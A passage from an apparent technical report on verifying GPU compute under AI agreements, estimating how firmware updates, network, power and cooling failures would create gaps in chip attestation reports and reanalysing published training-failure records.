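Planned maintenance can cause a longer gap in attestations than a crash because operators may have to stop using the GPUs before the update begins. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX H100, its eight-GPU server, requires operators to stop all GPU activity, including the command-line tool that reads the GPUs' status, because such activity can prevent the GPU boards' firmware from updating. NVIDIA also tells operators not to add monitoring services during the update. An attestation program uses the same driver as the status tool, so operators should presumably stop it too.

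Updating the main board and the GPU board takes about 90 minutes. The BMC takes a couple of minutes to restart, and the server then goes through a DC power cycle. Later the operator unplugs all the power supplies for five to six minutes and boots the server again. If each boot takes ten minutes, the in-band gap lasts nearly two hours, and each chip misses 11 or 12 reports. Updating the network cards takes another 30 minutes and another restart, but the GPUs could report during the installation.

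On some older servers, an operator moving from either of two early BMC versions to a much later one has to either install an intermediate version first or restore the factory settings afterwards.

New firmware takes effect only after a restart or power cycle. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, a BMC restart activates new BMC firmware, but firmware for the GPU board needs at least a DC power cycle, and the separate security chips (external roots of trust) need an AC power cycle. A GPU should therefore keep reporting its old measurements until it returns from the power cycle.

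An update to the BMC alone could interrupt design B without affecting design A. In an example in NVIDIA's *Updating the BMC*, writing the new firmware took 36 minutes, and the BMC then restarted. The operating system can stay up during that restart, since NVIDIA lets operators check from the server's own command line whether the BMC is back. The in-band reports should continue if the operator leaves the reporting program running and doesn't reboot the server.

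### Rolling gaps that operators can announce

Operators choose when to do maintenance, so they can send the verifier a list of servers, start times and expected durations in advance. They often update servers in batches, with spares filling in for each batch so that the rest of the cluster can keep working. The gaps in attestations then move through the cluster batch by batch.

Updating 2,048 eight-GPU servers in batches of 32, at two hours per batch, would take 128 hours, or a little over five days. During the update, 256 chips at a time, about 1.6% of the cluster, would send no attestations. An operator without enough spares might instead update all the servers at once between training runs, which would stop attestations from all 16,384 chips for two hours.

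Some maintenance recurs on a schedule. Google Cloud's *known issues* recommends resetting the GPUs attached to its A4 virtual machines, which use B200s, at least once every 60 days to avoid interruptions from firmware problems. If a 2,048-server cluster spread these resets evenly over 60 days, about 34 servers a day would reset their GPUs, or one server every 42 minutes. Each reset might be too short to cause a missed report.

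Confidential training on H100s could also need planned restarts because the H100 encrypts data moving between the GPU and the main processor using a counter that eventually runs out, after which transfers fail. In Protected PCIe, only restarting the virtual machine provides new keys, so an operator could schedule a restart rather than wait for the program to crash. The restart would cause a gap in attestations from all eight chips.

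If an operator announces maintenance, the verifier can expect a gap in attestations, but the announcement doesn't show what the chip did during it. An operator could announce a two-hour update, finish it in one hour and use the GPUs for something else in the remaining hour. The verifier could limit each server's maintenance hours and ask for a report immediately before and after each session. It should also compare identities afterwards, as it would after a repair.

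### New measurements after an update

A firmware update changes the measurements because they are hashes of the firmware. NVIDIA's list for its ConnectX-8 network card, for example, has one record for the firmware version and another for a hash of updatable firmware. A GPU that returns with new firmware should report the new version and different hashes, and the verifier needs matching reference values to check them.

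Those values may not be available. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a user on NVIDIA's forum points to a report that NVIDIA's reference service had no file for one version of the H200's board firmware. Every chip updated to such a version would fail attestation, as it would with a driver that NVIDIA hasn't listed yet. The verifier could prevent this by checking, before the first batch starts, that NVIDIA has published the reference values.

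During a rolling update, the verifier has to accept both the old and the new firmware because servers update at different times. It should record which version each server is due to run and when. If a chip reports the old version after the update ends, it has either missed the update or reverted, and the operator should explain which.

An update can also change the report's format. In October 2025, Google warned that new firmware had changed AMD processors' attestation reports from version 3 to version 4, and that software written for the old format might fail to read them. If a GPU update did the same, the reports would keep arriving but the verifier's software would reject them.

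Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* explains that one of Google's virtual-machine measurements omits the full firmware file so that firmware changes don't disrupt verification. That suits a cloud company that starts every virtual machine with its latest firmware. Under an AI agreement, this omission would hide changes that the verifier wants to detect, so the measurement would have to include the full file, and the verifier would have to update its reference values each time the firmware changes.

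## Network card, cable and switch faults

A network fault can stop a training job while every chip keeps sending attestations, or cut off attestations from thousands of chips while the job continues. Which happens depends mainly on which of the cluster's networks carries the attestations. The effects below are inferences from how clusters are wired and how attestation works.

### The four networks

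A large cluster typically has four networks. *From Detection to Recovery* describes the hardware for each in the 504-GPU B200 cluster:

| Network | Hardware in the 504-GPU cluster | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GPU links | NVLink | exchanges between the eight GPUs in a server |
| Training network | eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand ports per server | exchanges between servers |
| Storage network | 200-gigabit Ethernet | loading data and saving checkpoints |
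| Management network | separate Ethernet | administration |

The operators keep training, storage and management traffic on physically separate networks so that one kind can't interfere with another. If attestations travel over the management network, a fault in the training or storage network shouldn't stop them.

A server usually has two connections for management traffic. The operating system has an ordinary Ethernet port, which design A would use, and the management controller (BMC) has its own port, which design B would use. Some sites may connect both ports to the same switch, so a single switch failure would break both designs.

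### Faults on the training network

When a training network card fails, the GPUs behind it can't exchange results with other servers, and the job freezes or crashes. The GPUs still have power and a working driver, and their signed reports leave through a different port, so the failure shouldn't interrupt attestation.

The repair is more likely than the fault itself to cause a gap in attestations. The card is inside the server, so a technician normally has to shut the server down to replace it, which interrupts all eight attestation streams. That gap may start hours after the job stopped. An optical cable plugs in from outside, so a technician can usually replace it while the server is running, and a bad cable may cause no gap.

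Network card and cable faults don't produce Xid codes, because this hardware operates outside the GPU driver. In ByteDance's clusters, network cards that the operating system no longer recognised caused 5.7% of failures, and optical cables caused 0.9%. An operator who blames one of these faults for a gap in attestation reports would need records from the card or the switch, and would also have to explain why the reports weren't using the management network.

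A failed switch affects more servers. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, quotes the layout of two Meta clusters in his notes on a paper about their reliability. Each rack holds two servers and ten racks form a pod, so a pod has 20 servers, or 160 GPUs if each server has eight. Within a pod, Meta uses a "rail-optimized" network, in which each switch typically connects to the same-numbered network card in every server. If one of these switches failed, each of the 20 servers would lose one link.

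The network may be able to route traffic around the dead switch. Meta's researchers warn that without such measures, a cluster can lose more than half its bandwidth. Whether the job slows down or stops, all 160 GPUs can still report over the management network. Switches and cables caused 35 of the Llama 3 interruptions, and such faults need not have stopped any chips from reporting until somebody began a repair.

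If the reports instead share the training network, a failed card that was their only route out would stop the reports from all eight GPUs in its server. If the reporting software could switch to another card, the failure might not stop any reports. Similarly, a failed switch could stop the reports from all 160 GPUs in the pod or from none.

A flapping link, which repeatedly drops and comes back, would leave a more scattered pattern of missing reports. Suppose the reports share a link that drops for 20 seconds about once every five minutes, at irregular times. Without retries, a chip that reports every ten minutes would lose about one report in 15, or roughly ten a day. If the reporting software kept retrying for two minutes, no report would go missing, because every drop is much shorter than that.

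Link faults can also cluster in a few servers. Lockwood quotes Meta's finding that a handful of servers caused many of its InfiniBand-related job failures during a short period in the summer of 2024. Meta's health checks run every five minutes, and a serious failure makes the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to servers) remove the server immediately. The server's chips can keep reporting over the management network while the server awaits repair.

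### NVLink errors

NVLink errors were the most common identified type of failure in the 504-GPU cluster, accounting for five of 17 events in 55 days. The driver logged them as Xid 145 or 149. These errors stop the job, but attestation requests reach the GPU over PCIe, so the chip should keep reporting at first.

The gap comes later, when operators reset the GPU, which is the recovery step for both codes. They don't have to do this immediately, because the cluster's software isolates the affected server and moves the job to a spare. In ordinary mode, one chip should miss a report or two at some point after the job has moved. Under Protected PCIe, which requires a restart of the virtual machine, all eight chips would probably stop reporting together.

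Monitoring data from one of these failures suggests that the server's other seven GPUs could have kept reporting. Interrupts (signals from devices to the main processor) fell from about 300,000 per half-minute to between 70,000 and 100,000, and the training processes stopped. But the figures came from a monitoring program on the same server, so the server's operating system and its connection to the monitoring system were still working.

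The affected GPU probably couldn't have reported in that case, because it had also fallen off the bus (Xid 79). The same combination occurred on the same server 20 days later. A verifier told only of an NVLink error should therefore ask for the other codes from the same minute.

Another server had NVLink errors in two sessions on 23 October 2025, both times less than an hour after the session started. If the operators reset a GPU after each error, the verifier could see two short gaps in one day.

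The switches that connect the GPUs' NVLink ports can also be attested, as NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide describes for servers in Protected PCIe mode. If a verifier required valid reports from both the switches and the GPUs, a broken switch could make a server's set of reports incomplete while all eight GPUs were still reporting. Recording a separate result for each chip would avoid counting a false gap for each GPU.

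### Failed management switches and controllers

A failed management switch can block reports from many chips while training continues at full speed. The GPUs still exchange results over InfiniBand, but design A can't send its reports, and neither can design B if the BMCs use the same switch.

Training doesn't always continue, because the scheduler may also depend on the management network. If the scheduler loses contact with a server, it may treat the server as failed and restart the job without it. The server's chips would then be idle as well as unable to deliver attestations, although nothing is wrong with them.

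When a switch fails, every server behind it loses its connection at once, so the chips that go silent are the ones wired through that switch. In a layout like Meta's, losing a management switch that served one rack would silence 16 chips, and losing one that served a whole pod would silence 160, although Meta's management wiring may be different. Losing a higher-level switch that connects several pods could silence thousands. The silent chips may not all belong to the same training job, because the scheduler may assign neighbouring servers to different jobs.

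A verifier can use this pattern to check an operator's explanation if it obtained a wiring map beforehand. If the operator blames a switch that serves 20 servers, all 160 chips in those servers should stop reporting within one interval and return at about the same time. If only 40 stopped, or if some of the chips that stopped connect to a different switch, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

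A matching pattern doesn't prove that the failure was an accident, because an operator could unplug the switch. This matters more than with most hardware faults because the chips that stop reporting can still do useful work. A second reporting path through a separate switch would make both accidental and deliberate gaps less likely.

A failed BMC affects only one server. Its eight GPUs stop reporting under design B, but under design A they keep reporting and the job continues. Restarting the BMC may fix it. If not, the operator may need to cut all power to the server, which would interrupt reporting under design A as well. Without the BMC, technicians can't control the server's power remotely, so somebody may have to go to the machine. The operator could reasonably wait until the training job ends, and under design B the server's eight working GPUs would then send no reports for days.

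### Loss of the site's internet link

If a site loses its outside connection, reports from every chip there stop at once under designs A and B. Training can continue because the servers exchange data within the site. The chips could still sign reports, but they receive no new nonces. A 16,384-GPU cluster would miss about 16,384 reports every ten minutes.

One incident in Microsoft's cloud gives a rough idea of how long such a fault can last. *Microsoft Incident* (2025), the software company Graphisoft's repost of Microsoft's own review, describes a fibre cut in the Azure East US region on 18 March 2025. The cut and a failure in an internal tool disrupted connections for three and a quarter hours, and a second disruption that night lasted 70 minutes. The loss was intermittent and affected connections between parts of the region, not a site's internet link. In a complete outage as long as the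 first disruption, each chip would miss 19 or 20 reports, or about 320,000 across the cluster.

The verifier could ask the telecommunications company to confirm a fibre cut, since its confirmation is better evidence than the operator's own log. The verifier could also keep a sealed device at the site to issue nonces and store the answers. Designs A and B would then keep working during an internet outage, and the device would forward the results afterwards. The device wouldn't help if the management switch between it and the chips failed.

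### Late delivery of stored reports

Design C turns most of these gaps into delays. Suppose a management switch fails just after 09:00 and a technician replaces it just after 13:00. Each chip behind it signs and stores 24 reports, then sends them when the connection returns. If a chip's counter values run from 5,001 to 5,024 without a break, none of its reports is missing.

The amount of data should be manageable. Assuming a report and its certificates take up 10 kilobytes, one chip would produce about 1.4 megabytes a day. After a day offline, 16,384 chips would have about 24 gigabytes to send, which a one-gigabit link could carry in just over three minutes. A chip with 16 megabytes of storage could hold about 11 days of reports before it had to overwrite the oldest ones, and the counter would show how many had been lost.

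Until the reports arrive, the verifier can't tell whether the chips are disconnected or dead. It could mark the missing reports as pending and count them as gaps only if they don't arrive by a deadline, such as 24 hours after the connection returns.

NVIDIA's current verification service probably couldn't check design C's reports, because they have no nonce. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists an error code for a report with an empty nonce. The verifier would need its own checking software or a modified service.

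| Fault | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training network card, cable or switch | no gap before repair | no gap before repair | no gap before repair |
| Management switch serving both ports | gap for every chip behind it | gap for every chip behind it | late reports |
| Switch serving only the BMCs | no gap | gap for every chip behind it | no gap if the reports can use the other port |
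| One BMC | no gap | gap for eight chips | no gap if the reports can use the other port |
| Site's internet link | gap for every chip at the site | gap for every chip at the site | late reports |

The entries for design C assume that the chips keep their power and working firmware, and that their memory doesn't fill up.

### Outages of the verification service

NVIDIA runs its verification system as three services, which its status page lists separately (NVIDIA, 2025): the Remote Attestation Service, the reference-value service and the certificate-status service. The Remote Attestation Service relies on the other two, so an outage of any of them could prevent healthy chips from passing.

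Such an outage causes a gap only if the verifier never receives the chips' reports, which could happen if servers sent them straight to NVIDIA and the verifier received only the results. If the verifier gets the signed reports, it has each chip's answer to the nonce and knows when it arrived. It can finish the check hours later, because a late check, unlike a late signature, doesn't weaken the evidence.

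The error codes help to separate an outage from a failed attestation:

| NVIDIA code | Meaning | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 5001 | the certificate-status query failed | pending, check again |
| 5002 | a certificate has been revoked | failed attestation |
| 5008 | the download of reference values failed | pending, check again |
| 5009 | no reference values exist for this version | failed attestation |
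| 4010 | the nonce doesn't match | failed attestation |

For any of these errors, the service returns the error code and an empty result. If a verifier's software treats everything except a pass as a failure, it could fail a whole cluster of healthy chips during an outage. NVIDIA's local checking tool makes this mistake easier because it gives the same message when a reference file doesn't exist and when a network problem prevents the download.

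NVIDIA's service might also reject a retry as a replay. In the workflow that Nertney describes, the service stores each nonce for 24 hours, and the same server instance rejects a second request from the same device with that nonce. The service checks the nonce before the certificates and reference values, so if an outage interrupts those later checks, a retry of the same genuine report might be rejected. The verifier could avoid this by checking its stored reports with its own software.

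Changes to login requirements could also block a whole cluster at once. NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025) records that a change to the certificate-status service on 5 August 2025 was incompatible with older clients. NVIDIA also announced that all three services would require an API key, a kind of password for software, from 15 August. In June 2026, Intel still described the key for its Remote Attestation Service as optional, but warned that requests without one might be throttled. If 16,384 GPUs each report every ten minutes, they produce about 27 reports a second, so throttling could matter even when the service is working.

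We found no documented outage of NVIDIA's attestation services, but its other cloud services do go down. *NVIDIA NGC Outage History*, from the outage-monitoring site Pingoru, lists 14 outages between July 2025 and April 2026, lasting from 12 minutes to nearly 23 hours, with a median of about 100 minutes. None of the entries mentions an attestation service, and neither does the twelve-month list of affected components in Pingoru's *Is NVIDIA NGC down?*. This is weak evidence of reliability, because Pingoru tracks only eight components, which may not include the attestation services. An outage of median length would leave a 16,384-GPU cluster with about 160,000 unchecked reports.

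Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025), an incident report from a cloud company, describes a smaller attestation outage involving Intel processors rather than GPUs. After a network-related failure, the Intel service that produces attestations stopped, and no confidential virtual machine on the affected server could get one for 201 minutes. Phala had no alert for this and learned of the problem after 71 minutes, when a customer reported it. Engineers took almost two more hours to find the cause, then restored attestation within 17 minutes by restarting the service. If reports had been due every ten minutes, each virtual machine would have missed 20 or 21, and a verifier would have noticed the problem about an hour before the customer reported it.

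Local copies of the reference data would make outages at NVIDIA less disruptive. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores reference values and certificate status at the customer's site. Under an AI agreement, the verifier should control these copies, since an operator could tamper with them. An old copy might also lack a recent revocation. The verifier could accept reports provisionally during an outage and recheck them all once NVIDIA's services were back.

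## Power and cooling failures

A chip can't sign without power, so losing power leaves a permanent gap in its attestations under all three reference designs. The number of chips a power failure affects ranges from none, when a server has spare power supplies, to every chip on a site. The outage timelines below come from operators or from copies of their status updates. They contain no attestation data, so the gaps given here are estimates.

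### From one power supply to a whole site

The eight-GPU DGX H100 has six power supplies, two of them spare, so one can fail without interrupting attestations. Replacing the failed supply might interrupt them, because NVIDIA tells operators to make sure the server is idle, or to shut it down, before they install the new one. Idle GPUs can keep sending attestations, but a shutdown interrupts them from all eight GPUs.

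If fewer than three supplies work, the GPUs are off and only the management controller (BMC) is available, as in a DC power cycle.

NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether a DGX H100 server can run on three working power supplies. The DGX H100 guide describes such a server as running at reduced performance, but NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* requires four supplies. If an operator connects three of each server's supplies to each of two power feeds and one feed fails, either all the servers on it keep reporting or all of them stop, depending on which document is correct. With two supplies on each of three feeds, losing one feed leaves four, which is enough according to both documents.

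In a rack-scale system, many more chips share the same power equipment. The DGX GB200 rack (NVIDIA, 2025) holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays, each a server with four GPUs. Eight power shelves supply the rack, which draws about 120 kW. Each shelf can provide 33 kW, so four are enough. According to NVIDIA's *Power Supply Replacement*, technicians may swap a failed supply as long as four shelves are healthy.

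If all eight shelves lose power, 72 chips stop reporting at once. The BMCs stop too, because they draw their standby power from the same shelves. The switches that connect them to the management network also stop.

Under NVIDIA's instructions for power-cycling the rack, staff wait three to five minutes for the shelves to discharge, two for the BMCs to start, two more for the NVLink switches and five for the GPU trays. Assuming the driver and the first report take another two minutes, each chip would send no reports for about 14 to 16 minutes. If each chip reports every ten minutes, the rack would miss about 100 to 115 reports.

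After an accidental outage, the gap also depends on a setting in each tray. The operator can choose whether a tray turns on when power returns, stays off, or goes back to its previous state. Trays set to stay off produce no attestations until somebody turns them on.

Larger outages usually require more than one failure. Most data centres have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that powers the servers until generators start. While the UPS works, the chips keep reporting. Google Cloud (2026) describes an outage in which an underground cable fault cut a utility feed, control system faults kept the generators from starting, and the data halls lost power when the batteries ran down.

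The batteries can also fail. They did in a Google zone in Ohio on 29 March 2025, and services were degraded or unavailable for six hours and ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* (2025). If a 16,384-GPU cluster lost power for that long, each chip would miss 37 reports, or about 606,000 across the cluster.

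| What loses power | Chips that stop reporting | BMC |
|---|---|---|
| One supply in a server with spares | none | on |
| Four of six supplies in an eight-GPU server | 8 | on |
| All supplies in an eight-GPU server | 8 | off |
| One GB200 rack | 72 | off |
| A row of eight GB200 racks on one feed | 576 | off |
| A site with 16,384 GPUs | 16,384 | off |

The eight-rack row is only an example, and the table assumes that no second feed or battery takes over.

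### A simultaneous stop and a staggered return

Chips on the same power feed lose power together when it fails, so their reports all stop within one interval. Pingoru's *Lambda GPU Cloud incident* (2026) reproduces a status update about such an event at Lambda, a cloud company. Every GPU server in one data centre rebooted at 21:06 UTC on 14 February 2026. The servers came back quickly, but their storage had disconnected and customers' jobs failed. If the reboots took four minutes, the chips would have missed an average of 0.4 reports each.

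A cloud company can take far longer to restore its customers' work than its chips take to resume reporting. Nebius, another company that rents out GPUs, describes a fault on 26 February in its *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026). A short circuit in the cabling for the cooling equipment tripped the UPS and briefly cut power to some servers. They rebooted between 15:16 and 15:20, but Nebius didn't resolve the last customer problems until 13:34 the next day. A reporting program on the physical server might have missed one report, while a program inside the last virtual machine to recover could have missed about 134.

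After a longer outage, the operator may start the servers in batches to avoid overloading the power system and the services the servers need to boot. Suppose a cluster of 2,048 eight-GPU servers loses power for an hour, each server takes ten minutes to boot, and the operator starts 128 servers every ten minutes. Each chip in the first batch misses seven reports, and each chip in the last batch misses 22. The cluster misses about 238,000 reports in total, more than half of them because the servers start in batches.

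Rebooting can also change the GPUs' measurements. A GB200 tray checks for operating-system updates when it boots and installs any it finds. If an update includes a new driver, the measurements may change even though the operator had planned no maintenance.

Power may fail again while the servers are recovering. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) of an outage on 10 March describes planned electrical work that went wrong. After a backup UPS ran down, the automatic switches that move racks from one feed to another failed, and several racks lost power. The main events, in UTC, were:

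- 15:18: the racks lose power, and virtual machines across the region lose their outside connections.
- 17:04: the main network recovers.
- 19:53: power fails again briefly during the next stage of the work.
- 20:54: another brief power failure affects some recovering services until 21:06.
- 22:37: a further interruption affects a small group of services until 22:54.
- 00:50: Nebius reports that customers are no longer affected.

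If its reports used the same outside connection, a chip would have missed 10 or 11 of them during the first outage, even if it never lost power. A chip that was also cut off from 20:54 to 21:06 and from 22:37 to 22:54 would have missed another two to four. Nebius had announced a much smaller interruption, so even a verifier with the maintenance schedule would have seen unexpected gaps.

A few servers usually take much longer to return, either because the power loss damaged them or because the operator hasn't started them yet. On 7 May 2026, servers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost power during a cooling failure. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) quotes AWS saying it had restored power to some of them after nearly five hours. About 30 hours after the incident began, Couchbase's *Performance Degradation in AWS US-EAST-1 (AZ use1-az4)* (2026) reported that AWS had marked it as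 resolved but that a small number of its virtual servers were still impaired.

Healthy servers can also stay off long after the power returns. HPC at UCD's *Hive* (2026), a notice about a university computing cluster, announced at 17:23 on 26 August that a circuit breaker had tripped, affecting GPU servers among others. Power was back by 19:13, but staff kept the servers off until the next day. If staff turned them on at 09:00, each GPU would have missed about 94 reports due every ten minutes, compared with 11 for the power failure alone.

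### Thermal slowdown and thermal shutdown

When cooling fails, a GPU normally slows down before it shuts down. According to NVIDIA's *nvmlClocksEventReasons*, hardware thermal slowdown cuts the GPU's core clocks by at least half. As with other slow servers, its attestation reports should still arrive on time.

In a thermal shutdown, the GPU turns off to prevent damage and can't sign attestations. The shutdown would probably appear to the driver as a GPU that has fallen off the bus.

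The slowdown and shutdown temperature limits are only a few degrees apart. In *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user's readings show the shutdown limit five degrees above the slowdown limit. In another thread, *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature*, a workstation card slows down at 100°C and shuts down at 103°C. The limits may differ on the GPUs in large clusters.

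A whole server may also overheat and shut down. Its BMC should stay on standby power, so the operator may be able to retrieve a temperature log that explains the gap. If the rack's power equipment overheats and trips, the BMC loses power too.

When cooling fails, servers should shut down one after another as the room warms, because some run hotter than others. A verifier would see scattered gaps in the attestations that become more frequent, unlike the sudden stop when a power feed fails.

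### Pump failures and leaks in liquid-cooled racks

In a GB200 rack, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the processors and carries their heat away. Fans cool the other parts. A cooling distribution unit circulates the liquid. If its pumps stop and no spare takes over, the heat stays in the rack.

The rack's 120 kW could heat 100 litres of water by 20°C in about 70 seconds. This is a rough guide, because the GPUs would slow down and produce less heat as they warmed up. Still, a pump failure would probably force them to shut down within minutes. All 72 share a coolant supply, so they might stop reporting within an interval or two of one another. That would look more like a power failure than the gradual warming of a room.

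A leak can make an operator turn off healthy servers because liquid may reach electrical parts in neighbouring trays. Stopping the leak may also mean closing the valves that supply coolant to the whole rack. In the responses that NVIDIA recommends, the number of chips affected depends on where the sensors detect liquid:

| Location of the leak | Recommended response | Chips that stop reporting |
|---|---|---|
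| GPU tray | the tray's BMC starts a shutdown timer | 4 |
| NVLink switch tray | management software turns off the tray | none at first |
| Elsewhere in the rack | cut power to the rack and close its coolant valves | 72 |
| Along a row | cut power to every rack in the row and shut down its cooling unit | 576 in a row of eight racks |

A leak in a GPU tray should leave its BMC on, whereas a leak elsewhere in the rack or along the row turns off the BMCs as well. A leak in a switch tray may stop the training job, but the GPUs still have power and a working driver.

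An example log in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* contains four large-leak alarms, which cleared after 37 to 108 seconds. Three came from the same tray within three weeks. The log doesn't record whether the trays shut down. If a tray did, the gap in its attestations would last at least until it had rebooted, and much longer if staff inspected it first, as NVIDIA recommends.

### A storm at a GPU data centre

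The cooling failure at Nebius's us-central1 region on 19 August 2026 shows how scattered gaps can turn into a complete stop. Nebius's *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) reports that a storm-related event disabled both the cooling and building monitoring systems. No one received a building alarm, and engineers discovered the problem nearly two hours later, when components overheated.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Probable effect on reports |
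|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | cooling stops | none |
| 09:40 | GPU temperature alerts begin and the training network degrades | few or no gaps |
| 10:40–11:00 | overheated rack power systems trip | whole racks stop reporting |
| 11:00 | virtual machines have lost all outside connections | almost all remaining chips stop reporting |
| 12:11–12:26 | cooling units restart and racks regain power | some chips can sign but can't send reports |
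| 12:50 | outside connections return | chips that kept power resume, others follow |
| evening | Nebius restores most services | most remaining chips resume |
| 08:38 the next day | Nebius confirms that all reserved GPU capacity is back | the last reserved chips have resumed |

Air entering the servers reached 58.5°C, compared with NVIDIA's 30°C maximum for the DGX H100. Even so, only about a third of the region's virtual machines stopped. The rest kept running but lost their outside connections because all the network gateways lost power. A verifier outside the region might therefore have lost contact with every chip, although many were still on.

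These times give rough estimates of the gaps under design A, assuming reports leave through the same gateways and are due every ten minutes. A chip that stayed on would have missed 11 reports between 11:00 and 12:50. A chip whose rack lost power at 10:50 would have missed 12 if it could report again as soon as the connection returned. If the reporting program was in one of the 104 virtual machines that Nebius found and started at 20:53, the chip would have missed about 60. A reserved GPU that didn't come back until 08:38 the next day would have missed about 131.

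Repairs to some servers outside the reserved capacity took several more days. A chip that returned after three days would have missed 432 reports. Nebius doesn't give the number of GPUs in each group, so these figures can't be combined into a regional total.

Under design C, the 11 reports from each chip that kept power would have arrived late, and the verifier could then have identified the chips that had only been disconnected.

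An electrical fault too brief to turn off a server can also cause a long cooling failure. Google Cloud (2026) traced a cooling failure in the Netherlands in July 2026 to a three-millisecond voltage drop, after which protective equipment disconnected the utility supply. The incident interrupted non-GPU services for almost 15 hours. A GPU cluster that was off for that long would miss about 90 reports per chip.

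### Checking a claimed power failure

A chip without power can't do forbidden work, so an operator who wanted to hide such work might claim a power failure when the chips were only disconnected. The verifier could check this claim independently using the electricity company's meter. A cluster of 2,048 DGX H100 servers can draw up to about 21 MW, so the site's consumption should fall sharply if they all lose power. Generators and batteries could supply hidden servers without showing up on that meter, so the verifier would also need the generator and battery records.

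For a smaller outage, the verifier can compare the missing chips with a map of power feeds and cooling units, as it would with a wiring map after a switch failure. It has to allow for racks that stay up on a second feed. A cooling failure is harder to check this way because the order in which chips stop depends on local temperatures. Temperature logs from the BMCs could show whether the servers that stopped first were also the hottest, though those logs are the operator's own records.

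## Sorting the failures of reported training runs by the gap they would leave

Meta's published table lists 18 causes for the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3 training. Under design A, which sends reports over a separate management network, about a quarter of these interruptions should leave no gap in attestations when they happen, and about a tenth should stop attestations from a whole server. The rest were faults in a GPU, and Meta's label for most of those is too vague to sort them further. This sorting is an inference from the documented attestation procedure.

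### Four failure records

Besides the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, the 2024 Llama 3 record includes 47 planned ones, for firmware upgrades and for changes to settings or training data. Upgrades would interrupt chips' attestations, unlike data changes, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give the number of each. It also states that automated maintenance interrupted training at least once a day, which would mean at least 54 interruptions, more than the 47 planned ones. Some of the 32 unexpected interruptions for host maintenance may account for the difference.

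*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an even older record, covering seven months of faults at ByteDance in 2023, including one in a job on V100 GPUs, which are two generations older than the H100. The paper presents a system that finds a faulty machine by comparing its monitoring data with the other machines' data. It gives each fault type's share but no totals, so readers can't tell how often any one type occurs. On average, jobs had two faults a day, and finding the faulty machine by hand took more than half an hour.

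The newest large record with counts appears to be from Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, for which Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions. High-bandwidth memory was the top cause, at 22.9%. Faulty GPU compute, formerly the top cause, had fallen to 7.4% after Meta fixed specific faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. The Llama 3 proportions are therefore out of date even for Meta.

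*From Detection to Recovery*, by the software company Lablup, covers the smallest cluster in the most detail. Its data on 504 B200s run from August to December 2025. It counts 17 failures over 55 days, but elsewhere it reports 14 cluster downtimes, 21 failures of individual servers, and 23 training runs that ended abnormally. On 23 October, for example, two servers failed independently during one downtime. An operator could honestly report any of these numbers, so a verifier needs to know which kind of event they counted.

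Llama 3 had 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 eight-GPU servers per day, and the Lablup cluster had 4.9 failures. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions for the 32,000-GPU job. The Lablup cluster's 17 failures are too few to show that it was less reliable than Llama 3's cluster.

The mix of causes also depends on which jobs a record includes. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents across all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs, many of which were presumably small or experimental. Operating-system crashes, GPU memory errors and unavailable GPUs accounted for only 467 incidents, or 0.8%. Some of the CUDA errors were probably hardware faults, but even so, a verifier shouldn't apply these proportions to a single large run.

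### An error in the Llama 3 percentages

The 18 counts in Meta's table add up to 419, but the printed percentages add up to only 94.9%. The mistake is in the largest row, "Faulty GPU", where the count of 148 is 35.3% of 419 but the printed percentage is 30.1%. The other 17 percentages match their counts, so the count of 148 is probably right.

The mistake also affects the paper's statement that GPU issues caused 58.7% of unexpected interruptions. The printed percentages for the six GPU rows add up to 58.7%, but their counts add up to 268, or 64.0%. With the corrected figure, Meta had one GPU-related interruption per 3,300 GPU-days rather than one per 3,600. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) still repeats the 30.1% figure.

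### The Llama 3 rows under each design

The table sorts faults by the first effect each should have on attestations, assuming that reports travel over the management network and that the reporting program runs outside the training job.

| Llama 3 row | Count | Design A | Designs B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | 54 | no gap | same |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | no gap | same |
| Network card | 7 | no gap before repair | same |
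| Communication timeout | 7 | no gap | same |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | no gap before removal | same |
| Dependency | 2 | no gap | same |
| Host maintenance | 32 | eight chips | same |
| SSD | 3 | eight chips | possibly no gap before repair |
| Power supply | 3 | eight chips | same |
| Server chassis | 2 | eight chips | same |
| IO expansion board | 2 | eight chips | possibly no gap before repair |
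| CPU | 2 | eight chips | possibly no gap before repair |
| System memory | 2 | eight chips | possibly no gap before repair |
| Faulty GPU | 148 | unknown | unknown |
| GPU HBM3 memory | 72 | one chip, at the reset | same |
| GPU SRAM memory | 19 | one chip, at the fault or the reset | same |
| GPU System Processor | 17 | one chip, at once | same |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 6 | one chip if it shuts down, none if it slows | same |

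The first six rows contain 111 interruptions (26.5%), the next seven contain 46 (11.0%), and the last five contain 262 (62.5%).

The figure of 111 depends heavily on the reports using the separate network. If they shared the training network, the 42 interruptions caused by switches, cables and network cards could also block reports. Hung GPUs may also have caused some of the seven timeouts, and those GPUs would have stopped reporting.

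The 46 is probably too high. Meta counts unplanned host maintenance as a suspected hardware problem but doesn't describe the work, and some of those servers may have stayed on for tests. A failed SSD may not stop a server either. In the 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug made SSDs read-only, and a reporting program that didn't need to write to the disk might have kept running.

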